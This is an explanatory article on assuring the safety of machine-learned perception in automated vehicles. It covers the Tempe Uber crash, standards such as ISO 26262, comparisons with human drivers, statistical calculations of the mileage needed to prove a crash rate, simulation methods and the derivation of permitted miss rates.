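# Quality assurance of machine-learned perception in automated driving: crash rates, unforeseen scenes and model updates

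## What learned perception does, and why ordinary quality assurance does not fit it

An automated vehicle uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving. To do this, it must estimate where the road runs, what objects are on or near it, and how those objects are moving. Perception is the part of the system that produces these estimates from sensor data. It now depends heavily on learned models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Most of these models are neural networks. A neural network passes its input, such as a camera image, through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the constants in that arithmetic, called parameters or weights, until the outputs match a large set of labelled examples.

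Quality assurance is how a manufacturer establishes that a product does what it should. Carmakers have settled procedures for brakes, airbags and engine software, but these depend on someone being able to specify in advance what a component must do and then check that it does. They suit learned perception poorly, for reasons that are easier to see after tracing how the system processes a single pedestrian.

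### From sensor data to the brakes

*Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning Systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2018) divides the driving system inside a vehicle into perception, planning and control. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres a second) and a person 40 metres ahead, 3 metres to the side of the car's path, is walking towards that path at 1.4 metres a second. The camera records a detailed grid of coloured pixels but does not measure distance directly. The lidar times the reflections of its laser pulses, which gives accurate distances but only a handful of points on a body that far away. The radar works similarly with radio waves, and measures speed along the line of sight well but shape poorly.

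Next, in detection, a learned model marks the regions of the data that contain an object. Classification assigns each object to one of a fixed list of classes, such as pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle. Many networks detect and classify in one pass. Fusion combines the results from the different sensors. Tracking then links each detection to earlier detections of the same object to form a path with a speed and a direction. The software uses the path and the class to predict where the object will be over the next few seconds. Planning compares that prediction with the car's intended path and determines whether to brake, and control converts the decision into brake pressure.

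In this example the person enters the car's path after about 2.1 seconds. The car arrives after 3.0 seconds, when the person is a little over a metre into the path. Braking steadily at 3 metres per second squared, the car needs 30 metres to stop, so it must begin within the next 10 metres, or three-quarters of a second. If the sensors report ten times a second, perception has about seven readings in which to find the person, classify them and establish which way they are walking. A tracker can bridge one missed reading, but it cannot work out a direction for somebody the detector has found only once. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a study from the car-parts maker Bosch, describes networks losing objects in this way, detecting them only sporadically over a short video although the scene has hardly changed.

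The chain failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, covers the crash in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, radar detected her roughly six seconds before the impact and lidar soon after, but the software could classify someone as a pedestrian only near a crosswalk. For about five seconds the classification switched between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. The software predicted that she would move along the neighbouring lane when it classified her as a vehicle or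 bicycle, and that she would stay still when it classified her as an unknown object. Each change of class also started a new track, which discarded the earlier positions that would have shown her crossing.

WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reported that the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the crash. The car was doing about 43 mph when its sensors first registered the pedestrian, about six seconds before the crash. At that speed, it would cover about 115 metres in six seconds and 23 metres in 1.2 seconds, and it would need some 26 metres to stop under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared. Classification and tracking, both parts of perception, had used up the time needed to stop, and the system predicted her path wrongly because it had misclassified her. These errors arose because the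 designers had made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The limits on where the car could operate did not help, since it was on an established test route.

### Who drives, and under what conditions

A human operator sat in the Uber car to supervise it. What perception has to achieve depends on whether there is such a person. The usual vocabulary for this comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), widely known as J3016, published by SAE International, a standards body of vehicle engineers. It sorts driving automation into six levels according to which roles the human and the system have.

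| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Taking over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Human user, on request |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System, in all conditions | System | System |

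SAE International's levels define roles by what the system's design expects, so a driver who stops watching the road with a Level 1 cruise control engaged is still the driver. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the levels because it intervenes only for a moment and does not take over any part of driving for a sustained period. "Automated driving system" refers only to Levels 3 to 5.

A system at any level from 1 to 4 has an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which it is designed to drive. These can include the area, road type, speed, weather and time of day. Waymo's driverless taxis are Level 4 vehicles whose domain is chosen city streets. Until January 2026 Mercedes-Benz offered a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams at up to 40 mph. Tesla has let owners use its "Full Self-Driving" feature on all kinds of road, but as a Level 2 system that a person must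 supervise.

In a supervised (Level 2) system, the driver is supposed to see any pedestrian that perception misses, so the manufacturer's safety case includes the driver's attention. In a driverless system, nobody is there to catch the mistake. Crash figures for the two kinds of system therefore measure different things. A Level 2 car's crash record reflects the software and the driver together, and doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

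### How carmakers assure ordinary software

Engineers draw the conventional process as a V. Down the left side, they write requirements for the vehicle, break these into requirements for each component, design the component and write its code. Up the right side, they test the code against the design, the component against its requirements, and finally the whole vehicle. For a brake light, the requirement might be that the lamp comes on within a tenth of a second after the driver presses the pedal. A designer specifies which signal the software reads and how often, a programmer writes a few lines, a colleague inspects them, and a tester presses the pedal and times the lamp. If the lamp is late, engineers can find and correct the line responsible, and can usually show that the correction affects nothing else.

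ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, sets rules for this process. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) describes how engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause and rate each by how often the vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could arise, how well the driver could control it, and how badly someone could be hurt. Together, the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D requiring the most rigorous development and testing. For software, the prescribed practices include inspecting the code and measuring structural coverage, which is the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests have run.

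Some of this already fits a driverless car poorly, because there is no driver whose ability to control the car can be rated. A larger problem is that perception can fail without any malfunction. A camera can work perfectly and a processor can execute every instruction correctly while the network labels a pedestrian as a vehicle. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a fault. Structural coverage also stops being a useful measure. In hand-written software, a branch that no test has entered may contain an error. A typical network runs much the same arithmetic on every image, so a test on one photograph can run almost all of the code while giving almost no evidence of how the network will handle the next photograph.

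### Four missing properties

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, who work at the Japanese car-parts supplier DENSO, examined where a learned model breaks the chain of requirement, design and verification. Their 2018 paper set out the open problems. The longer version, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019), reduced them to four things that a learned model lacks: a requirements specification, a design specification, interpretability and robustness.

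Nobody can specify in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so in practice the test data take the place of the requirement. Developers usually split one body of recordings into training data and test data. The two parts resemble each other, so a good score shows that the model can handle data similar to its training data. Nobody knows how either part relates to what vehicles will meet in service. The DENSO engineers propose first writing a specification for the test data, based on the conditions expected on the road, with a required performance for each condition. A reviewer could have found Uber's omission in Tempe by reading a list of the road users the system had to handle, but a gap in a million training images is harder to find because no document lists what the images leave out.

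The design specification is missing because training sets the parameters, and a large network may have hundreds of millions of them. Engineers can record the network's structure, the training data and the random numbers used to start training. They can use these records to reproduce the model, but not to explain it. They also cannot make a local repair, a problem Kuwajima and colleagues describe as "change anything, change everything". If engineers add night-time pictures of cyclists to fix one fault and retrain the model, its handling of pedestrians at noon may change too.

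Lack of interpretability means that an engineer can observe every number inside the network and still not know why it missed a particular person. Some methods mark the region of an image that most influenced the output. These help with debugging, but they do not identify a cause that predicts which other cases will fail, as the brake-light engineer could. Abrecht and colleagues conclude that this leaves mostly statistical tests that treat the network as a black box.

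Robustness concerns small changes in the input. Ordinary testing assumes that similar inputs produce similar results, so that a few well-chosen tests can represent many. Networks can break this assumption, because noise too slight for a person to notice can turn a correct answer into a wrong one with high confidence. Running the model on a fixed test set cannot reveal this, so the DENSO engineers suggest measuring how much one can disturb a given image before the answer becomes wrong.

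They also checked how the four gaps affect SQuaRE, an established family of software quality standards whose measures are mostly ratios of counts. They judged only 20 of 1,464 combinations (366 countable elements, each against four gaps) to be affected, but these include elements of functional correctness, fault tolerance and mean time between failures, which are central to any safety claim. Functional correctness, for instance, is one minus the number of incorrect functions divided by the number of functions considered. If detecting a pedestrian is a function, it is unclear whether detecting an old person with an umbrella is the same function or another, so there is no firm number to divide by. The classification is the three engineers' judgement, and other engineers might classify the combinations differently.

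Swedish practitioners reached a similar view. Borg and colleagues held six workshops with industry partners in a project that included Volvo's car and truck companies, using a camera-based animal detector as the common example. The participants could not say whether ISO 26262 should treat a network as a software unit or a component, or what complete test coverage would mean for one. They also asked whether a misclassification could count as a hardware failure, for which the standard sets numerical targets. The analogy is doubtful because hardware fails at random, whereas a network that misses one person in dark clothing may well miss the next. In an accompanying survey of 49 practitioners, 29 said their organisations found machine-learned features particularly difficult to verify, and 10 thought their organisations were well prepared. It was a convenience sample, and only 20 respondents worked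 mainly on cars. Borg and colleagues concluded that new standards were needed because amending ISO 26262 would probably not be enough.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also called ISO/PAS 8800, has since taken up the missing requirements and design specifications, with chapters on deriving safety requirements and managing datasets. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) finds that it gives guidance on robustness and explainability, but that the standards together still do not cover every limitation of neural networks. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 also assumes that the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle has already been converted into error rates for the learned component, which leaves that step open.

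### Three practical difficulties

The gaps create three problems for a company that wants to put driverless vehicles on the road. First, it has to prove that its vehicles crash less often than human drivers, but serious crashes are so rare per mile that this takes an enormous amount of driving. Second, its vehicles will meet scenes they were not designed for. When electric scooters appeared in cities, many detection datasets had no class for them. As Abrecht and colleagues note, a model trained on those datasets would generally label the rider a pedestrian, though a scooter moves several times faster than someone on foot. Third, the company has to change the model after deployment, because streets change and people discover faults.

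These problems make one another worse. An unforeseen scene requires new data and a retrained model. Retraining can change behaviour anywhere, so the old model's miles become weaker evidence about the new one. A company that delays the update to preserve its crash record leaves its cars driving with a known fault. But with updates every few weeks, each version may be replaced before it has driven far enough to establish a crash record. A larger fleet gathers miles faster, but it also meets unforeseen scenes faster, so the next update comes sooner.

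## Setting a crash-rate target and calculating the miles that would prove it

A crash-rate target limits how often a fleet may have a certain kind of crash, usually per million miles. To set one, a developer must decide which crashes to count and which drivers to compare the fleet with. Both choices affect how far the fleet must drive to show that it has met the target, sometimes by a factor of more than a hundred.

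### Which crashes to count

The broadest measure in common use is police-reported crashes, many of which only damage property. On its public safety page, Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers on narrower outcomes: an injury of any severity to anyone involved, an airbag deployment, and a serious injury or death. The narrowest measure counts only deaths.

Minor crashes are frequent enough to measure quickly, but they matter less, and a fleet could halve its parking scrapes without preventing any deaths. The data on human drivers' minor crashes are also poor. US drivers don't report 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes to the police, according to the estimate Waymo uses, while operators of driverless fleets must report even light contact. Counting crashes in which an airbag deploys avoids some of these problems. An empty robotaxi on its way to a passenger has no occupants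 to injure, which makes its injury rate look better, but its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard.

Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries because, if the measure left deaths out, a technology that turned serious injuries into fatal ones would appear to improve safety.

A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A fleet operator counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human rate must count crashed vehicles too. Otherwise, in this example, the fleet would look twice as dangerous as it is. According to Waymo's page, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

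### Which driver to compare with

The easiest reference is the average driver in the area, because police forces and road agencies already collect the crash and mileage data. This comparison measures the effect on public health, in terms of whether there are fewer injuries than if people had driven the same miles.

The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, asleep or reading their phones. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, says that 41% of fatal crashes involve alcohol, 10% distraction and 2.5% fatigue. It uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Removing 41% to exclude alcohol would leave about 0.64. This is only a rough estimate for sober drivers, because alcohol may be present in a crash without causing it, and because the miles driven by drunk people should also be subtracted but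 nobody has a reliable count of them.

Waymo works around the lack of mileage by simulating a human driver in particular situations. Its NIEON model (non-impaired, eyes on the conflict) represents a sober driver looking at the hazard when it appears. The engineers fitted the model's response time, which varies with how the situation develops, to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes, and added a model of braking and steering. They can then substitute NIEON for the automated vehicle in a reconstructed crash and compare the outcomes.

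*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, compares Waymo's software with the NIEON driver model in simulations of fatal crashes that happened over ten years in Waymo's service area in Chandler, Arizona. It covers 16 conflicts in which another road user did something surprising and the simulated Waymo vehicle had to react. Waymo's software avoided 12 collisions and removed 93% of the serious-injury risk, while NIEON avoided 10 and removed 84%. The study is more useful as an example of the method than as a measure of the software's advantage, because the difference is only two collisions and Waymo's own staff did the study.

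NIEON is a demanding benchmark because it always watches the road, which no real driver does. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) report in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that the simulation also tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and credits NIEON with whichever works best, whereas a person would have to choose one. But the comparison covers only the last seconds before a collision, and NIEON starts each conflict with the speed and position that the Waymo vehicle had. If the software habitually approached junctions too fast, NIEON would start with the same excess speed, and the comparison would miss the fault.

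*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026), from Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presents a newer model that covers more of the driver's behaviour. The model draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience that treats perception and action as ways of keeping surprise low. The simulated driver estimates distances from how large another vehicle looks and how fast that image grows, and cannot detect growth below a threshold. It then predicts many possible paths for the other vehicle, favouring those that obey the rules of the road. Surprise builds up when events depart from what the driver expects and wants, and once it passes a set level the driver looks for a new plan. The driver can consider only a limited number of plans, and moving its foot between the pedals takes 0.2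 seconds.

In one simulated run from the 2025 preprint, the model is following a car at 15 metres a second, 1.5 seconds behind, when the car ahead brakes hard. The model takes 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 for surprise to reach the threshold, and 0.2 to move from one pedal to the other, so it begins to decelerate 1.4 seconds after the other car braked.

Schumann and colleagues tuned the model by hand on two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car entering the driver's lane, and then tested it without further tuning on a third, a car turning into the driver's path at a junction. The model matched human response times and choices of manoeuvre fairly closely, although when an oncoming car strayed only partly into the lane, the model steered at least half a second later than people did. When the oncoming car headed almost straight for the driver, most of the 20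 or so people in the driving simulator crashed, and the model crashed in 82% of runs. Allowing the model to consider ten times as many plans reduced that to 52%.

That result makes the model harder to use as a standard. Waymo (2026) calls its version ReD, for Reference Driver, and presents it as a benchmark of careful and competent human driving. But a model that reproduces how ordinary people drive will sometimes set a low standard. In the head-on case, a driving system could crash four times in five and still match it. Fitting the model to human data cannot determine how much planning ability a competent driver should have, so someone has to decide that separately.

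### What the law asks for

Legislators have mostly chosen the attentive driver as the benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a phrase that echoes the test for careless driving in British criminal law. The Act also aims for road safety as a whole to be better with the vehicles than without them, so British policy includes both a standard of conduct and a target for average safety.

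UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, uses nearly the same wording. It requires the system to match a "competent and careful" human driver's ability to avoid a crash, and it models that driver with a fixed response time. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend heavily on the situation, so a figure that is fair for one kind of conflict may be too generous or too strict for another.

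EU Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, also suggests a rate of one death per ten million hours of operation as guidance for bringing a system to market. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well under half the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. At 60 mph it would be 0.17, so the same hourly target is stricter per mile for a motorway lorry than for a city taxi.

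The two approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same vehicle, because a system may have a crash rate well below the average and still cause a crash that any attentive driver would have avoided.

### When a good average is not enough

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who writes about automated vehicle safety, is among those who argue that a lower average cannot by itself make a vehicle acceptable, partly because it can hide a change in who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers on certain streets would seriously injure 80 people in vehicles and 20 pedestrians, while a driverless fleet covering the same miles injures 10 people in vehicles and 30 pedestrians. Total serious injuries fall by 60%, but injuries to pedestrians, who gain little from the service, rise by 50%.

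The other part concerns negligence. A person who drives through a red light and injures somebody cannot use twenty years without a crash as an excuse. Koopman sees no reason to let a company offset one vehicle's negligence against crashes that other vehicles in its fleet avoided.

Developers can address the first point by setting separate targets. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo does this in its collision-avoidance tests. The software must perform at least comparably to NIEON within each group of scenarios, defined by the type of conflict and the other road user, so that good results with cars cannot hide poor ones with cyclists. Verifying separate targets on the road takes more miles. Based on the figures on Waymo's page, human drivers covering its fleet's miles would have about one pedestrian injury crash for every eleven injury crashes of all kinds. Proving a given percentage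 improvement for pedestrians therefore takes about eleven times as many miles as proving it overall, and proving it for a smaller group, such as wheelchair users, would take far more.

A common reply to Koopman's wider point is that delay also injures people. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study in which introducing vehicles only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The argument is sound for total harm, provided the vehicles are safer and keep improving. It doesn't justify the extra risk some pedestrians now face, or settle whether a particular manoeuvre was negligent. The sensible course is to keep both tests and treat being safer on average as a minimum requirement.

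### Miles needed if nothing goes wrong

Once the outcome and the human rate are chosen, the proof that needs the fewest miles is a run of driving with no such event. Let *R* be the human rate per mile. If the fleet were only as safe as human drivers, its chance of driving one mile without an event would be 1 − *R*, and its chance of driving *n* miles without one would be (1 − *R*)ⁿ. For a small *R*, this is almost exactly e^(−*Rn*).

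To claim with confidence *C* that the fleet's rate is below *R*, the developer needs that chance to be no more than 1 − *C*. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would then get through so many miles unscathed only rarely. Setting e^(−*Rn*) equal to 1 − *C* and solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) / *R*

For 95% confidence, the fleet must drive −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, times the distance in which human drivers would average one event, without having an event itself. For deaths, at 1.09 per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles, the figure Kalra and Paddock give. For serious injuries, at Waymo's Phoenix benchmark of 0.10 per million miles, it is 30 million miles, and for any injury, at 1.95 per million, it is about 1.5 million.

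| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles with no event (95% confidence) | Miles to show a rate 20% lower (95% confidence, 80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash, US | 1.90 | 1.6 million | 65 million |
| Any injury, Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.5 million | 63 million |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle, Phoenix | 1.32 | 2.3 million | 94 million |
| Serious injury or death, Phoenix | 0.10 | 30 million | 1.2 billion |
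| Death, US | 0.0109 | 275 million | 11 billion |

The US crash and death rates are for 2013 and come from Kalra and Paddock. The other rates are Waymo's benchmarks, which use data to June 2026. Injuries in Phoenix look as common as all police-reported crashes nationally because Waymo counts each vehicle in a crash, adjusts for unreported injuries and includes only city streets.

Human crash rates vary by place and year, and a higher rate makes the target easier to meet and reduces the miles needed to prove it. San Francisco's benchmark for serious injury is 0.39 per million miles, so proving that a system meets it would take under 8 million miles, about a quarter of the Phoenix figure. The national death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 and 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, the 275 million miles required at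 the 2013 rate would fall to 224 million.

If one death occurs, the same 95% claim needs about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. The developer can't restart the count after each death, because a fleet that starts over often enough will eventually, by luck, drive 275 million miles without one.

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Only a fleet far safer than human drivers is likely to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet that was 20% safer, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, would average two or three deaths over that distance. To prove the improvement, its operator would have to show that its death rate was too far below that of human drivers to be due to chance.

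Kalra and Paddock calculate this by treating the number of deaths as random, with a typical variation equal to its square root. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet that is 20% safer than human drivers would average about 43 deaths, compared with 54 for human drivers. That difference of 11 is just enough to pass a test at 95% confidence. Half the time, though, the fleet will have more deaths than its average and fail the test, even though it really is 20% safer. The test's power, which is its chance of detecting a real improvement, is therefore only 50%.

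For 80% power the distance rises to 11 billion miles, with about 99 deaths against 124. In general the required miles are

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *R*)

where *A* is the improvement as a fraction, *z*₁ is 1.645 for 95% confidence and *z*₂ is 0.842 for 80% power. The *A*² makes small improvements so expensive to prove. For a 5% improvement Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion miles. Large improvements are much cheaper, which is why a fleet that avoids most injury crashes can establish the fact while one that is slightly better cannot.

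Kalra and Paddock consider even these figures optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the human crash rate is known exactly. This assumption adds little statistical error when the comparison is with a large city or a whole country, where people drive so many miles. Under-reporting of crashes and changes in human driving still make the human rate uncertain, and more fleet miles do not remove that uncertainty.

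Some researchers object that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes a Bayesian alternative. The assessor first uses the engineering evidence to state how confident they are that the vehicle meets a stricter goal, then updates that confidence with the miles driven. In a simplified example, suppose the death rate is either a tenth of the human rate or equal to it, and the assessor is 90% sure beforehand that it is a tenth. Then 76 million miles without a death would raise that confidence to 95%. An assessor who began at 50% would need 300 million. If one death occurred, the first assessor would need about 311 million miles in total to reach 95%.

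The saving comes entirely from the 90% prior confidence, which somebody has to justify. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list of safety engineers by a researcher who has worked on this approach, defends the approach as more realistic than Kalra and Paddock's but concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. This is especially difficult for learned perception, because the evidence for the prior confidence comes largely from tests, which are weaker when requirements and design specifications are missing.

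### The proof needs the deployment it is meant to justify

Kalra and Paddock calculate that a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and more than 500 years to cover 11 billion. A developer can shorten this by adding cars, but putting many thousands of them on public roads would mean deploying the system before completing the test needed to approve its deployment.

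A supervisor in each car makes testing safer but prevents some crashes, so the recorded crash rate is not that of the automated system alone. Developers can simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's vehicles drove 6.1 million miles in 2019 with 47 contacts, 29 of which occurred only in such simulations. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes these contacts, including some in which a pedestrian or cyclist struck the Waymo vehicle. Each simulated contact depends on assumptions about how the other person would have reacted.

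Replaying recordings through the perception software doesn't solve the problem either, because too many pictures would need labelling. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that one fatal accident occurs per 2.5 to 50 million hours of driving, during which a single camera takes between 180 billion and 5.4 trillion pictures. Consecutive pictures are nearly identical, so a developer could label fewer, but even one every ten metres over 275 million miles would mean labelling 44 billion.

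In practice, companies expand in stages, and early miles can rule out very bad performance. If a system caused serious injuries at ten times the rate of human drivers in Phoenix, it would average one every million miles and have only a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without one. A small pilot can therefore reveal such a dangerous system while limiting the harm it does. Kalra and Paddock recommend such pilots, with liability shared among developers, insurers, government and consumers, and regulation that changes as results come in.

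Waymo had driven 271 million rider-only miles by June 2026, across many software releases. That is close to Kalra and Paddock's minimum for deaths, but Waymo still considers it too few for a statistical comparison of deaths alone. Waymo had to base its decision to carry the first passengers without a driver on other evidence.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Close calls happen far more often than collisions, so several researchers have tried to estimate collision rates from them. They commonly measure how close a call was by the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If that gap falls to zero, the two collide. An analyst records the smallest gaps over a period and fits a curve to them using extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to estimate hundred-year floods. The analyst then extends the curve to a gap of zero to estimate how often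 collisions would occur.

Praveen Songchitruksa and Andrew Tarko, in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation* (2006), tested this on right-angle collisions at 12 junctions with traffic lights. At seven of them, the estimate fell within the range supported by the historical crash record. Their simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation could give estimates about as precise as four years of crash counts. That would take far less time, but a method that missed at five of 12 junctions is a poor basis for a safety claim, and it was tested only on human drivers.

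The method assumes that collisions are more extreme outcomes of the same process that produces close calls. This is plausible for human drivers who brake a little late, but perception failures can make it false. A vehicle that detects pedestrians reliably and brakes early will record comfortable gaps for millions of miles, and none of those gaps contains information about a person it fails to detect at all. In Tempe, the car lost track of where Elaine Herzberg was going, which is a different kind of failure from braking slightly later than in earlier encounters. Near misses can help to estimate how often planning and braking leave very little margin, but they give little warning of a rare class of object that perception misses.

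### Oversampling dangerous events in simulation

Simulation lets testers choose which events to test. Kuwajima and colleagues concluded from the mileage figures that developers would have to reproduce rare scenarios in simulation and on test tracks. They cite PEGASUS, a German industry project that describes a scenario by parameters such as speeds and distances. The tester draws a value for each parameter from its distribution.

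If the tester draws dangerous values as rarely as they occur in traffic, most of the computing simulates uneventful driving. Importance sampling draws them more often and corrects for it afterwards. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously close in one encounter out of 10,000, and the automated vehicle crashes in one out of 100 of those. The true rate is then one crash per million encounters, and seeing 100 crashes would take 100 million simulated encounters. If the tester makes half the encounters dangerous, 100 crashes take only 20,000 runs. Dangerous encounters are then 5,000 times as common as in traffic, so each crash is counted as 1/5,000 of a crash, and the estimate is still one per million.

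In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan and elsewhere trained simulated traffic to behave dangerously at critical moments, while tracking how improbable each action was. They report that this made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At the upper figure, 11 billion miles would become 110,000.

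The estimate then depends on the probabilities in the traffic model. If the model assumes one dangerous cut-in per 10,000 encounters but three actually happen, the estimated crash rate from cut-ins is three times too low, however many simulations the computer runs. An event that the model cannot produce contributes nothing to the estimate. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests do not rely on such probabilities. Kusano and colleagues explain that the test scenarios are not weighted by how often they occur, so the tests can compare the software with NIEON in a given kind of conflict but cannot produce an overall crash rate.

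A simulator that gives the driving software a correct list of nearby objects tests planning and control, but not the kind of perception errors that began the Tempe crash. Kusano and colleagues therefore feed the software recorded or simulated sensor data, including noise. Simulated data help only if the learned perception model makes the same mistakes on them as it would on the road, and checking this requires real-world measurements of how often and in what conditions the model fails.

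## Specifying and testing the perception model

Engineers who train a pedestrian detector need a limit on the detector's own errors, such as the share of pedestrians it may miss, and a test they can finish before release. To derive that limit from a crash rate for the whole vehicle, they also have to estimate how often the car meets a pedestrian it could hit and how often failing to detect one ends in a serious crash.

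### From a crash rate to a permitted miss rate

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A developer sets a limit of one serious crash per 10 million miles and allows missed pedestrians to cause 10% of these crashes, or one per 100 million miles. Once every 100 miles, the car has a critical encounter, in which it will hit a pedestrian unless it reacts. One miss in ten ends in a serious crash, and in the rest the pedestrian gets clear or is only slightly injured.

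In 100 million miles the car has a million critical encounters. Ten misses among them would cause one serious crash on average, which uses up the allowance. The permitted miss rate is therefore ten in a million, or 1 in 100,000 encounters. As a formula:

permitted miss rate = crash allowance per mile / (encounters per mile × share of misses that end in a serious crash)

With these numbers, that is 0.00000001 / (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.00001.

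*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, by Werling, Faller and colleagues, describes a calculation of this kind from the development of BMW's first Level 3 system, a feature for motorway traffic jams. It multiplies how often a scenario occurs by the probabilities that the car behaves wrongly, that a collision follows and that somebody is hurt. In one example, which the automated car meets once in 50 hours, a vehicle has stopped between two lanes and the car ahead steers around it. If the automated car doesn't react, it will certainly collide, and one collision in ten is fatal. If one fatal crash is allowed per billion hours, the car may fail to react in one of every 2 million encounters. Werling and colleagues chose such numbers to explain the method, and they don't describe the real car.

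If the planned sensors can't meet a limit that strict, the developer can restrict what the system does. In another example, Werling and colleagues advise against offering automatic lane changes because the permitted failure rate looks unrealistically low for the sensors. The developer can also take some of another hazard's allowance, but that hazard then needs a stricter limit. In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic suggest giving perception as a whole between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk. They call for more research on that range because it is only an assumption.

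Multiplying averages can hide risk. Suppose 80% of encounters happen by day and 20% at night, and the probability that a miss ends in a serious crash is 5% by day and 30% at night. Averaged over all encounters, that probability is 10%. A detector that misses nobody by day and 1 in 20,000 pedestrians at night has an average miss rate of 1 in 100,000. But all its misses happen at night, when they are more dangerous, so the fleet would have three times the permitted number of serious crashes. Werling and colleagues recommend using cautious estimates in such cases, or splitting the scenario into narrower ones.

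### What counts as a miss

The requirement "detect pedestrians" is too vague to test. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) propose that a perception requirement should define the concept to be perceived and list the properties the model must determine, such as a pedestrian's position, size, motion and activity. For each scenario, it should also give a detection range and limits on uncertainty and delay. They define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a rider nor inside a vehicle. This definition includes someone pushing a bicycle, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe, whether or not they use a crosswalk.

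The detection range depends on how the car brakes. A car braking steadily from 30 mph, as in the earlier pedestrian example, needs 30 metres to stop. The developer could therefore count a pedestrian as missed if the software has no stable track of them, including a direction of travel, by the time the car is 30 metres away. A pedestrian detected in only a few scattered frames would count as missed. If the software has a stable track at 30 metres and the car still doesn't brake, the fault lies in planning or control, which need their own allowances.

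With a fixed threshold, a late detection counts the same as no detection, even though braking late still lowers the collision speed. Under hard braking at 7 metres per second squared, the same car stops in about 13 metres. It hits the pedestrian at about 14 mph if it starts to brake 10 metres away, at about 23 mph if it starts 5 metres away, and at 30 mph if it never brakes. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which each sensor channel detects the object, and convert that distance into a collision speed and an injury risk. Counting every late detection as a miss is simpler and more conservative.

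### How many encounters the test needs

The formula for miles without a crash also works for encounters without a miss. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs −ln(0.05) / 0.00001, or about 300,000, independent encounters without a miss. If one miss occurs, the number rises to about 474,000.

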